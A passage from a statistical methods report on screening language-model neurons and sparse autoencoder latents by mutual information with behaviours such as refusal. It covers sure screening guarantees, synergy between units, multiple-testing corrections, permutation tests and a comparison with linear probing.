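The probability of losing a relevant variable then shrinks at least as fast as $\exp(-Cn^{1-2\kappa}/\ln n)$, up to a constant factor. The number of variables kept must grow faster than $n^{2\kappa+\tau}$, so more must be kept when signals are weak or variables are strongly correlated.

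Later proofs, which use a threshold, show most clearly why $p$ can grow exponentially with $n$. Suppose every relevant unit has a true score of at least $2\delta$. If every estimate is within $\delta$ of the truth, a cut-off at $\delta$ keeps all the relevant units. If each estimate misses by more than $\delta$ with probability at most $ae^{-bn\delta^2}$, the chance of losing any of $s$ relevant units is at most $s\,ae^{-bn\delta^2}$, whatever the total number of units. The total matters when the researcher keeps a fixed number of units, because irrelevant units can then displace relevant ones. To rule this out, all $p$ estimates must be accurate, which is likely if $\ln p$ (about 13 for 524,288 units) is small compared with $bn\delta^2$.

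### Scores for nonlinear relations

This argument does not require the score to be a correlation. *Ultrahigh dimensional variable selection* (2008) fits a small model to each variable alone and ranks the variables by the model's loss, lowest first. If the model can be any curve and the loss is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability the model assigns to the true label, the lowest possible loss is the conditional entropy $H(Y\mid X_j)$. Ranking by loss is then the same as ranking by mutual information.

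Maximum correlation is the highest correlation that any transformations of two variables can produce. If $Y=X^2$ and $X$ has a standard normal distribution, the ordinary correlation is zero and the maximum correlation is 1. Huang and Zhu (2014), in *Model-Free Sure Screening via Maximum Correlation*, proved the sure screening property for maximum correlation without assuming any particular form of relation. Distance correlation compares the joint distribution of two variables with the one that independence would produce. Like maximum correlation, it is zero only under independence, but Huang and Zhu consider it less sensitive in small samples.

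Deng and Zhang use sliced independence. They sort the examples by activation, cut them into slices of equal size and measure how much less the outcome varies within slices than overall. The calculation takes about $n\ln n$ steps per variable and depends on the activations only through their order. Chi-squared scores are available for categorical variables. In *Adjusted Pearson Chi-Square feature screening for multi-classification with ultrahigh dimensional data*, Ni, Fang and Wan (2017) point out that the first guarantee for these scores held only in a limited setting, and that the usual adjustment for variables with different numbers of categories often works badly.

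*On Exact Feature Screening in Ultrahigh-dimensional Binary Classification* (2022) lists several more scores for binary labels, including the accuracy of a classifier trained on each variable alone. The R package *Model-Free Sure Independent Screening Procedures* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes many of the scores in this literature.

With a binary label, the choice matters less than this variety suggests. If the behaviour occurs in a share $\pi$ of examples, the squared maximum correlation and the true value of the sliced score are both equal to

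$$\eta_j^2=\frac{\text{Var}\big(\Pr(y=1\mid X_j)\big)}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

$\eta_j^2$ is the share of the label's variance that the unit explains through a relation of any shape. If the activations are in bins, the chi-squared statistic divided by $n$ estimates the same quantity. When $\pi$ is one half, mutual information in bits lies between $0.72\,\eta_j^2$ and $\eta_j^2$. For example, the U-shaped toy unit has an $\eta_j^2$ of 0.36 and mutual information of 0.28 bits. With unlimited data, rankings by mutual information and by $\eta_j^2$ could therefore order a pair of units differently only if the larger $\eta_j^2$ was less than 39% above the smaller. The rankings can differ more for rare behaviours.

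The choice of estimator still matters in finite samples. In *fastHDMI*, Yang, Asgharian and colleagues (2024) used 149,955 brain measurements from about 1,000 people and simulated outcomes that depended on a small number of them. For binary outcomes, binned mutual information was best at finding those measurements when the outcome depended on their squares, and ordinary correlation was best when the dependence was linear.

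### Proofs for mutual information

Mutual information also has the sure screening property. *Entropy-based model-free feature screening for ultrahigh-dimensional multiclass classification* (2016) proves this for information gain, which is the mutual information between a variable and a class label, and covers both categorical and continuous variables. *Feature Screening via Mutual Information Learning Based on Nonparametric Density Estimation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves it for mutual information computed from estimated densities.

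For a fixed number of bins $r$ with fixed cut points, the plug-in estimate depends only on $2r$ observed shares, and each share differs from its true value by more than $\epsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. In a large sample, all the shares are therefore likely to be accurate, and so is the estimate. The guarantee then covers every unit whose binned mutual information exceeds some fixed amount, but not units whose information is lost in binning. If $r$ grows with the data, the bias of $(r-1)/(2n)$ nats must stay small compared with the information of the weakest relevant unit, or at least be the same for all units.

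Proofs for related scores have similar conditions. The estimator must become finer as data accumulate, but not too quickly:

- Huang and Zhu build their curves from spline functions, whose number must grow more slowly than $n^{1/7}$. At 2,000 examples, $n^{1/7}$ is about 3.
- Deng and Zhang assume a minimum signal of order $n^{-\gamma}$. If the relation is smooth and the activations have no heavy tails, the number of slices must grow faster than $n^{\gamma}$.
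- *Local independence feature screening for nonparametric and semiparametric models* (2015), which uses kernels, has a bandwidth that shrinks as a power of $n$. It also requires each variable to have a bounded range and a density that never gets close to zero within it.

Most units don't meet the last requirement. Neurons with rare, very large activations have densities close to zero over much of their range, and a sparse autoencoder latent has no density at zero because it is exactly zero on many inputs. For these units, a guarantee based on bins is more relevant than one based on smooth densities.

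### Applying the guarantee to a network

The theorems contain constants that a researcher can't know, so they don't give a minimum sample size, but the chi-squared approximation allows a rough estimate. Suppose almost all of 524,288 neurons are unrelated to a behaviour, and a researcher scores them using ten equal-frequency bins and keeps the top $n/\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. With 2,000 examples, the lowest kept score would be about 0.011 bits. After allowing for bias, a relevant neuron would need about 0.008 bits of binned information for an even chance of being kept. With 200 examples, it would need about 0.09 bits. The unit described earlier, which matters only in the top 3% of its activations and has 0.026 bits of information in ten bins, would almost certainly be kept with 2,000 examples but usually missed with 200.

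These figures are optimistic, because in a real network many units are related to the behaviour without contributing to it. The sure screening property allows any number of them into the kept set. Guaranteeing that the kept set equals the relevant set requires stronger conditions. Reese, Dai and Fu (2018), in *Strong Sure Screening of Ultra-high Dimensional Categorical Data*, assume that irrelevant variables have no correlation with the outcome. *Nonparametric Independence Screening in Sparse Ultra-High Dimensional Additive Models* (2009) assumes that they are independent of the relevant variables. Neither assumption is plausible for neurons that read the same residual stream. Huang and Zhu argue that screening can tolerate many false positives because it is only a first step, which is reasonable if the later steps can remove them.

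Correlated units can also displace relevant ones. If 300 neurons respond to weapons and most refusals concern weapons, those neurons could fill all 263 places, and the screen would miss a weaker but separate contributor to refusal. Fan and Lv's theorem limits the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix to exclude this, but networks may well exceed the limit. That eigenvalue is at least $1+(p-1)\bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the average correlation between different variables. For 524,288 neurons with an average correlation of only 0.01, this lower bound is more than 5,000, whereas the theorem assumes that the eigenvalue grows more slowly than $n$. Deng and Zhang's theorem has no such condition, but it covers a screen that keeps every variable scoring above a threshold, however many there are.

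When units are redundant, it is unclear which ones the guarantee covers. Huang and Zhu call a variable relevant if the distribution of the outcome, given all the variables, depends on it. If two neurons are exact copies, either one makes the other unnecessary, so the relevant set is not unique. Redundancy is more extreme when the variables include the complete state of a late layer, which determines the model's output probabilities. Given that state, an earlier unit adds no information about the output, even if it caused the behaviour. A marginal screen tests each unit separately, so it can still find the earlier unit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

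Finally, *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) notes that the property requires keeping at least as many variables as are relevant, so the relevant set must be small. Gurnee and colleagues' probes for false statements kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, nearly four times as many as the $n/\ln n$ rule keeps at 2,000 examples. For information spread that widely, the rule would drop relevant neurons even if the scores were perfect.

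### Two units that matter only together

Suppose units A and B are each on in half of all examples, independently of each other, and a model refuses when exactly one of them is on. This is the exclusive-or function, or XOR:

| Unit A | Unit B | Share of examples | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 25% | No |
| Off | On | 25% | Yes |
| On | Off | 25% | Yes |
| On | On | 25% | No |

The model refuses half the time whether A is on or off, so A has zero mutual information with refusal, and the same is true of B. Together, A and B determine whether the model refuses, so they carry the full 1 bit. More data would not help a marginal screen find them, because their true individual scores are zero. The guarantee doesn't apply because both units violate the minimum-signal condition. Tile colour in the Othello network has nearly this structure, since it depends on both "mine" and whose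 turn it is.

Cancellation can also hide a variable in a linear model. Fan and Lv simulated

$$Y=5(X_1+X_2+X_3)-15\sqrt{\rho}\,X_4+\varepsilon$$

in which all the other variables have a correlation of $\sqrt\rho$ with $X_4$ and of $\rho$ with one another. The positive contributions that $X_4$ shares with the first three variables exactly offset its own negative one, so its correlation with $Y$ is zero. All the variables follow a joint bell curve, so its mutual information with $Y$ is zero as well. With 1,000 variables and 70 examples, correlation screening never found all four relevant variables in 200 simulated datasets.

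Exact cancellation requires a coincidence, though. If A and B are each on in 60% of examples instead of 50%, each has 0.028 bits of mutual information with refusal. With 2,000 examples, that would usually be enough to put a unit on the list.

A network that computes XOR also tends to create units that a marginal screen can find. With "on" as 1 and "off" as 0, one way to compute it is

$$A+B-2\max(0,\,A+B-1)$$

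The second term needs one rectified neuron, which fires only when both units are on. This neuron has 0.31 bits of mutual information with refusal, although A and B each have none. Screening later layers can therefore reveal the computation even when screening misses its inputs, and the researcher can then trace which units feed that neuron.

### Searching for combinations

Fan and Lv screen repeatedly to find hidden variables. They select a few variables, fit a model to them, subtract its predictions from the outcome and screen the remaining variables against what is left. In the four-variable simulation, this found all the relevant variables every time. Once the model includes the first three, their contributions no longer mask that of $X_4$.

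Repeating the screen doesn't solve XOR. If A were already in the model, a screen using conditional mutual information would find B at once, because $I(B;Y\mid A)$ is 1 bit. But the screen has no basis for selecting A first. *Interaction Pursuit with Feature Screening and Selection* (2016) presents a method that screens for interacting variables and has its own sure screening theorem. The method still scores variables one at a time, and the theorem assumes that those scores carry enough information about the interacting variables.

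The direct solution is to score pairs of units. *Strong Sure Screening of Ultra-high Dimensional Data with Interaction Effects* (2018) proves a guarantee for this, which requires a minimum signal from pairs. A network with 524,288 units has about $1.4\times10^{11}$ pairs. At the speeds Gritsai and colleagues measured, scoring them would take more than two years with MIST and about 90 years with the method of Kraskov and colleagues.

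Counting is much faster. For on-off units, matrix products give the tables for all pairs in about $5\times10^{14}$ multiplications for 2,000 examples, which a modern GPU can do in minutes. Ten bins per unit would take about a hundred times as much work, and the bias would be 0.036 bits for a pair, compared with 0.003 for a single unit. There are still too many larger combinations to screen, with about $2.4\times10^{16}$ triples alone. *Marginal and Interactive Feature Screening of Ultra-high Dimensional Feature Spaces* (2019) also identifies computation as the main limit beyond pairs.

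A search that needs less computation pairs each of the 263 top scorers with every other unit, which gives about 138 million pairs, a thousandth of the full number. This finds a combination if at least one of its units scores highly on its own. For example, if A is on in 50% of examples and B in 60%, A alone has 0.029 bits of mutual information and B has none, so A could be among the top scorers and be paired with B.

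The joint score of a pair needs care, because any pair that contains one highly informative unit will score well. Partial information decomposition separates the possibilities. As Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain, it divides the information that two sources carry into redundant information, which either source provides, unique information, which only one provides, and synergy, which only the two together provide:

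$$I(A,B;Y)=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_A+\text{Un}_B+\text{Syn}$$

Each unit's own mutual information is the sum of its unique part and the redundant part. XOR is pure synergy, and two identical units have only redundancy. The two units' scores and their joint score give three measurements for four unknowns, so a researcher must define one of the unknowns separately. A common definition sets the redundancy to the smaller of the two units' scores, which makes the synergy the joint score minus the larger one. Riedl and Rosas note that the full decomposition is intractable for six or more sources.

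### Synergy in language models

Some evidence suggests that trained language models contain a lot of synergy. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They recorded the size of each head's output while a model generated 100 tokens, then measured synergy and redundancy over time for every pair of heads. In Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, synergy was relatively high in the middle layers, and redundancy dominated the early and late ones. They found the same pattern among the expert modules of DeepSeek V2 Lite. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of components reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding noise to random ones.

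*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) also points to the middle layers. On 500 school mathematics problems, the most important heads in TinyLlama, a small model, were mostly in layers 8 to 16 of 22. The study measured importance by the Shapley value, a head's average contribution across different combinations of heads, and approximated it using pairs of heads.

These results are a reason to try pair screening in the middle layers first, but they don't show how much a marginal screen would miss. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured how pairs of components predict their own later activity, not a labelled behaviour such as refusal. They studied whole heads and experts, not neurons, and they used output size, which discards the sign.

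Their method also defines redundancy as the smaller of the two units' individual scores, so a pair can have synergy without resembling XOR. Suppose two independent units are each on half the time, and the probability of refusal is 0.1 with neither on, 0.5 with one on and 0.9 with both on. Each unit alone has 0.12 bits of mutual information with refusal, and together they have 0.27. The pair has 0.15 bits of synergy by this definition, but a marginal screen would easily find both units.

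## Testing hundreds of thousands of units at once

In a large enough screen, some irrelevant units will outscore units that matter. Suppose the activations of 524,288 neurons, as many as in the largest Pythia model discussed earlier, are unrelated to a behaviour and to one another. A researcher scores each neuron against a balanced label, using ten equal-frequency bins. Because of the link to the G-test, each score in nats, multiplied by $2n$, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with nine degrees of freedom. The largest of 524,288 draws from that distribution averages about 44.7. The top score therefore averages about 0.16 bits with 200 examples and 0.016 bits with 2,000.

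These top scores are about five times the average plug-in bias. That bias is the same for every neuron here, so chance variation, not bias, distorts the ranking. With 200 examples, an estimate of 0.1 bits is three times the bias, but about 560 uninformative neurons would rank above a neuron with that estimate.

The highest score expected by chance rises slowly with the number of units and falls quickly with the number of examples. In the smallest Pythia model, which has 12,288 neurons, it would be about 0.13 bits with 200 examples. Cutting the number of neurons by a factor of 43 lowers it by only a fifth, while using ten times as many examples lowers it by a factor of ten.

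### Two error rates

A cutoff can limit either of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the units tested. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the units that pass, counted as zero if no unit passes.

*The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) illustrates the difference with a trial of a drug for patients whose breast cancer had spread to their bones. Six of the trial's 18 outcomes were reported as significant, without any correction. Limiting the family-wise error rate to 5% leaves two of them, and limiting the false discovery rate to 5% leaves four.

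Controlling the false discovery rate is usually better for making a shortlist of units to study further, since a few false positives only add some extra work. A claim about one particular neuron requires controlling the family-wise error rate, because a list with few false positives overall can still include that neuron by mistake.

### Five corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For a family-wise rate of 5% and 524,288 units, each unit needs a p-value below about $9.5\times10^{-8}$. With ten bins, that requires a score of at least 0.018 bits with 2,000 examples, or 0.18 bits with 200. The correction is valid however the units are correlated, because the probability that at least one useless unit passes can't exceed the sum of their individual probabilities of passing.

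Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its cutoff, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate and $m$ is the number of units. Like Bonferroni, it remains valid however the units are correlated, and it never passes fewer units. In a screen this large it rarely passes more, because even after 1,000 units have passed, the cutoff is only 0.2% looser than Bonferroni's.

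The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate to $q$. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th smallest p-value satisfies

$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and passes the $k$ units with the smallest p-values. If nearly all units are useless, about $m\,p_{(k)}$ of them have p-values that low by chance, so the rule keeps the expected number of false positives below a share $q$ of those that pass. If 1,000 neurons pass at a $q$ of 5%, the cutoff is 0.012 bits with 2,000 examples, and about 50 of the 1,000 would be false.

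Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that this procedure works if the tests are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence. Their proof covers one-sided tests on normally distributed statistics that have no negative correlations. Mutual information ignores the direction of a relation, so that case doesn't show whether a screen meets the dependence requirement. Deng and Zhang call this requirement nearly impossible to verify.

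For any other dependence, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure replaces $q$ with $q/(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m)$. With $m = 524{,}288$ units, the divisor is 13.7. If 1,000 units pass, the mutual information cutoff rises from 0.012 to 0.015 bits. If fewer than 14 pass, the procedure is stricter than Bonferroni.

Deng and Zhang use this procedure instead of keeping a fixed $n/\ln n$ variables, and they prove that it retains the sure screening property. They also prove that it limits the false discovery rate, but only with far more data than most screens have. For $m$ units, $m\ln m$ divided by the number of relevant units must be much smaller than the cube root of the number of slices. With 524,288 units, 1,000 of them relevant, and 1,000 slices, the first quantity is about 6,900 and the cube root is 10. The condition is this strict because they take p-values from a normal distribution, which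 only approximates the distribution of chance scores.

The permutation maximum avoids such approximations:

1. Shuffle the labels among the examples, leaving every unit's activations in place.
2. Score all units against the shuffled labels and record the highest score.
3. Repeat about 1,000 times.
4. Pass the units whose real scores exceed 95% of the recorded maxima.

Using the same shuffled labels for every unit preserves the correlations between units. If a hundred neurons are nearly identical, their chance scores rise and fall together, so they raise the maximum chance score little more than one neuron would.

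The method is a form of the Westfall–Young procedure, which Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011) analyse in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*. It limits the family-wise error rate however the units are correlated, as long as each unit's score depends only on its own activations and the labels. If the units form $B$ independent groups of identical copies, the cutoff for each p-value is close to $\alpha/B$ instead of $\alpha/m$. But if 524,288 neurons formed 50,000 such groups, the mutual information cutoff would fall only from 0.018 to 0.016 bits.

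Meinshausen and colleagues also prove that, as the number of tests grows, no other single cutoff with the same family-wise error rate detects more. The proof assumes that few units are relevant and that the units form independent groups, each much smaller than the square root of the number of groups. If 524,288 units were split into equal groups, each group would need to have well under 80 units. Neurons that read the same residual stream probably don't form such small, independent groups, so the cutoff based on the maximum may not be optimal for them, but it still controls the family-wise error rate.

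| Correction | Limits | Correlated units | Cutoff with ten bins and 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Family-wise error | Any correlation | 0.018 bits |
| Holm | Family-wise error | Any correlation | 0.018 bits |
| Permutation maximum | Family-wise error | Any correlation, and gains from it | 0.018 bits or less |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | False discovery rate | Only some positive dependence | 0.012 bits if 1,000 pass |
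| Benjamini–Yekutieli | False discovery rate | Any correlation | 0.015 bits if 1,000 pass |

Even when a procedure limits the false discovery rate, correlation between units makes the result of any one screen less predictable. For example, 300 near-identical useless neurons pass or fail together, so one screen may have no false positives and the next may have hundreds. Copies of a relevant neuron cause a different problem by increasing $k$, which loosens the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff for all the other units.

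### Knockoffs

Another way to limit the false discovery rate is to compare each unit with a knockoff, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other units as the original but adds no information about the label. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, trained a logistic regression on autoencoder latents and their knockoffs together. Each latent's score was the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. A useless latent is as likely to have a negative score as a positive one, so the number of scores below $-t$ estimates how many useless latents score above $t$.

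The method selected 129 latents of the small model Pythia-70M as related to the sentiment of 4,096 film-review sentences, with a target rate of 10%. But it tested only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, because it needs more examples than latents to estimate their correlations. The regression is linear, so it would miss a symmetric U-shape. The knockoffs also assume that activations follow a bell curve, which poorly describes latents that are usually zero. For example, one of the three highest-scoring latents was active in only 5.2% of sentences.

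Enkhbayar suggests reporting that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", but the method only limits the average share of false positives over repeated screens, so the share in any one screen can be higher.

### The price of detecting any shape

A test that can detect any relation needs stronger evidence than one that detects only linear relations. A linear test compares $nr^2$, where $r$ is the correlation, with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. With 2,000 examples and the Bonferroni correction, the linear test's threshold is equivalent to 0.010 bits. The threshold for the ten-bin score is higher, at 0.018 bits, because ten bins give an uninformative unit more ways to appear informative by chance.

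A linear relation is therefore easier to find with the linear test. It needs about 0.010 bits of mutual information for a 50% chance of passing the linear test and about 0.015 bits for the same chance of passing the ten-bin test, so the binned test needs about 50% more data to detect the same relation. A linear relation with a correlation of 0.13 would pass the linear test in about 68% of samples and the binned test in about 22%.

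The binned mutual information test is better than the linear test at detecting U-shapes, but how much better can depend on the sample size. The lopsided U-shape described earlier has a correlation of 0.14. With 2,000 examples, the linear test would find it more than 80% of the time, so the main benefit of mutual information is to rank the unit higher. With 200 examples, the linear test would almost never find it, while mutual information would find it about 97% of the time, using one bin for each of the unit's three values.

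A researcher who doesn't know the shape of the relation can run both tests and give each one half of the permitted error rate. This raises the thresholds only slightly, to about 0.011 bits for the linear test and 0.019 bits for the binned one. The combined screen loses little sensitivity to linear relations and can still find U-shaped ones.

### Making permutation affordable

A permutation p-value for one unit is based on how many shuffled scores reach the real one. If $b$ of $w$ shuffled scores do, Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, recommend

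$$p=\frac{b+1}{w+1}$$

instead of $b/w$. If the unit is useless, its real score is as likely to take any rank as the shuffled ones, so it comes first with probability $1/(w+1)$, not zero. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that counting the unshuffled labels as one of the permutations makes the test exact under certain conditions.

The difference is tiny for one test but serious for many. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes, none related to the outcome, with 1,000 shuffles each. The $b/w$ formula gives about 30 of them a p-value of zero, which passes any correction. With 524,288 neurons unrelated to the behaviour and the same number of shuffles, about 520 would pass.

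With the correct formula, getting a p-value below the Bonferroni cutoff of $9.5\times10^{-8}$ takes more than ten million shuffles. Doing this for every neuron separately would require more than five trillion scores. Even small screens can have too few shuffles. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, measured mutual information between task variables and each unit in networks of 250 units. They used 10,000 shuffles per unit and Holm's method with a family-wise rate of 1%. The smallest p-value obtainable by counting is 1/10,001, but Holm's first step requires a p-value of at most 0.01/250, or 1 in 25,000, so no unit could have passed if they had relied on counting alone.

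If there are no ties, equal-frequency bins solve this problem because all units can share one set of shuffles. Each shuffle assigns the positive labels at random to ten bins of the same size. A researcher can simulate a hundred million shuffles once and look up every unit's p-value in the results. Heller and colleagues make the same argument for tests based on ranks. In their example of 20 million pairs of yeast genes, separate tests would need about ten billion permutations per pair. Alternatively, a researcher can shuffle the full dataset 20 times and pool the results across 524,288 neurons, which gives 10.5 million chance scores. Correlated neurons make this pool less informative than its size suggests.

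The permutation maximum depends on how the units are correlated, so computing it requires the real activations, but only about 1,000 shuffles. A matrix product gives the counts for all units, bins and shuffles. For 2,000 examples, it takes about $10^{13}$ multiplications, about a fiftieth of the work of scoring every pair of on-off units.

Ties at zero change the null distribution, because a latent that is active in 60 examples has different bin sizes from one that is active in 600. Breaking ties at random keeps the same null distribution for all latents but causes the dilution described earlier. If tied values are given their average rank instead, the latents no longer share a null distribution.

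If zero has its own bin and the other bins depend only on the number of positive activations, latents that are active on the same number of examples have the same null distribution. A dataset of 2,000 examples therefore requires at most about 2,000 simulations, however many latents there are. For an on-off table, Fisher's exact test gives the p-value without shuffling. Scores from different null distributions aren't comparable, so the permutation maximum should use the smallest p-value in each shuffle instead of the highest score.

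Some latents are on too rarely to pass the Bonferroni cutoff. With a balanced label and 2,000 examples, a latent must be on in at least 25 examples to pass an on-off test, even if those examples all have the same label. Dropping rarer latents before looking at the labels excludes none that could have passed, and it makes the cutoff less strict for the rest.

### Repeating every choice in the shuffles

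If a researcher picks the token position, layer or number of bins that gives a unit its highest score, they must repeat the same search for each shuffle. Otherwise they are comparing the best of several real scores with shuffled scores that each come from a single attempt.

Pospelov and colleagues measured the effect in their mouse recordings. For each pair of neuron and behavioural variable, they chose the time delay that gave the highest mutual information, from 17 or 25 candidates, but did not repeat this search in the shuffles. After they destroyed the real alignment between neurons and behaviour, about 5 pairs in 1,000 still passed a p-value cutoff of 0.001, compared with 1.4 in 1,000 when the delay was fixed at zero.

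To compensate, they also require a pair's mutual information to exceed its chance level by at least 0.04 bits. With both criteria, they expect only 2–3% of accepted pairs to be false positives. This minimum also helps in large datasets, where even a negligible dependence becomes statistically significant.

Pospelov and colleagues save computation by testing every pair against 100 shuffles, then testing further only the pairs that score higher than all 100. They fit a gamma distribution to the shuffled scores so that they can estimate smaller p-values than they could by counting shuffles. At a threshold that 1% of shuffled scores exceeded, the share under the fitted curve was typically 1.1%. A screen of half a million units would need the curve to be accurate at probabilities of one in ten million, which is much harder to check.

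### Tokens from the same prompt

The calculations so far assume that examples are independent, but tokens from the same prompt aren't, because they share a topic, a style and often a label. If a researcher collects 50 tokens from each of 40 prompts and labels every token by whether the model refused the prompt, the dataset has 2,000 rows but only 40 independent refusal decisions.

If the correlation between bin memberships of tokens from the same prompt is 0.1, chance scores are roughly $1+49\times0.1=5.9$ times as large as with independent rows. A useless unit then scores about 0.019 bits on average, above the Bonferroni threshold. Shuffling individual tokens would not reveal this inflation, because it breaks up the prompt groups that cause it.

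The remedy is to shuffle the labels of whole prompts, so that all tokens from one prompt receive the same new label. Reducing each prompt to one activation, as most studies do, has a similar effect. Prompts can also form groups, such as several paraphrases of one question or several answers sampled for it, and each group should stay together in the shuffle.

When labels change over the course of a sequence, a researcher can instead shift the whole sequence of labels by a random amount, moving any that run off the end back to the start. This breaks the labels' alignment with the activations, but neighbouring labels still tend to resemble each other. Pospelov and colleagues used these circular shifts because they measured neural activity through calcium signals, which change slowly. In their simulations, 5% of the pairs were truly related. Only 6–13% of the pairs detected by tests that treated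 every time point as independent were real, barely better than picking pairs at random.

When examples are grouped by prompt, units also can't share one null distribution. Two neurons with the same bin sizes can differ in how strongly their activations cluster by prompt, and the neuron with more clustering gets higher scores by chance. The permutation maximum still works if the researcher shuffles whole prompts and converts each unit's score to a p-value before taking the maximum, so that the most clustered neurons don't set the cutoff for all the others.

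### Rare behaviours

If a behaviour occurs in 1% of 2,000 examples, the screen has only 20 positive cases, an average of two per bin. The chi-squared approximation is unreliable with so few, but simulating random assignments of the examples to bins still gives correct p-values.

With only 20 positive cases, an irrelevant neuron can look informative by chance. Among 524,288 independent irrelevant neurons, there is about a 21% chance that at least one has 12 or more of the positive cases in a single bin, and about a 1.5% chance that at least one has 13 or more. A relevant neuron would therefore need about two thirds of the positive cases in one tenth of its activation range to stand out. With fewer than eight positive cases, no neuron could pass the Bonferroni cutoff, even if all the cases fell in one bin.

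When positive examples are rare, adding negative ones hardly helps. The precision of a comparison between two groups depends on $n_1n_0/n$, where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 20 positives among 2,000 examples, this is 19.8, and adding negatives can't raise it above 20. With 200 positives among 2,000, it is 180. Heller and colleagues prove that their tests eventually detect any dependence, but the proof requires both labels to keep a substantial share of the data as it grows. It is therefore best to search for more prompts that produce the behaviour, although the scores then describe the enriched mix of examples.

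### Inflated scores and fresh data

The highest scores in a screen tend to overstate the true mutual information, even for relevant units, because a chance overestimate helps a unit reach the top. For example, a neuron with 0.010 bits of true mutual information, tested with ten bins and 2,000 examples, passes the Bonferroni threshold in about 12% of samples. When it does, its estimate averages about 0.021 bits, twice the true value. Subtracting the usual bias leaves about 0.018 bits, because that correction doesn't account for selection.

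Testing the selected units on fresh examples removes this inflation. The researcher ranks the units on one part of the data, fixes the shortlist, cut points and all other choices, and then scores only the shortlisted units on the other part. All examples from the same prompt or question must be in the same part. The new estimates still have the ordinary plug-in bias, but they are no longer inflated by the chance variation that helped put units on the shortlist. The correction for multiple testing is also milder because it covers only the shortlisted units.

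In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) chose latents on 7,063 prompts, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure within each task, and made all later measurements on 1,755 other prompts. Enkhbayar, in contrast, reports a classifier accuracy of 77.4% on the training sentences, so this figure may partly reflect overfitting.

Splitting the data makes the screen less sensitive. Suppose a researcher uses half of 2,000 examples to choose the top 100 neurons and the other half to test them with a Bonferroni correction. A neuron then needs about 0.021 bits of mutual information for an even chance of passing both stages, compared with 0.015 bits in a single test on all the data. If the only question is whether a dependence exists, a single test with a sound null is better. Splitting is worthwhile when the size of the dependence matters, or when the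 researcher tried many analyses and can't repeat them all on each shuffle of the data.

Shuffling labels and testing on fresh examples cannot show that a dependence comes from something the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which standard brain-scan analyses found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper argues that probing and sparse autoencoders can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

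A network with random weights still passes on information about its input, so some of its units can have real mutual information with refusal. These units would pass a permutation test and pass again on fresh prompts, so a stricter correction for multiple testing would not remove all of them. A screen can adapt the random-weights control that Li and colleagues used for Othello by running the same prompts through a copy of the model with random weights, keeping the trained model's behaviour as the label, and comparing the mutual information scores from the two networks.

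## Mutual information ranking compared with linear methods in practice

In the most direct comparison of mutual information with linear scores inside language models, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found that the two performed almost equally well. They ranked MLP neurons in seven Pythia models for more than 100 features of the input text, such as whether a passage is in French or whether a named person is an athlete. For each feature, layer and ranking method, they kept the top one to eight neurons, trained a logistic regression on those neurons alone and tested it on held-out text.

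They measured success by F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true positives that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, so it is high only if both are high. The table gives the F1 on the best layer, averaged over models and features, and the running time:

| Ranking | 1 neuron | 3 neurons | 8 neurons | Seconds |
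|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.30 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1-regularised regression | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53 |

With two labels, the F-statistic ranks neurons in the same order as absolute correlation. L1-regularised regression ranks them by their weights in a linear probe with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights. Optimal sparse probing searches for the best set of neurons of a given size for up to one minute.

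Ranking neurons by mutual information never beat ranking them by mean difference, and it took about 110 times as long. Most of that time was spent on the nearest-neighbour estimator. A binned estimate is much faster because it only has to sort each neuron's activations and count labels.

The regression probably led with eight neurons because it weighs all the neurons together, which makes it less likely than a one-at-a-time score to choose eight near-duplicates. The shape of any relation probably has little to do with the lead. With one neuron, duplicates don't matter, and the regression did worse than every method except random choice.

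### Why a near-tie was likely from the start

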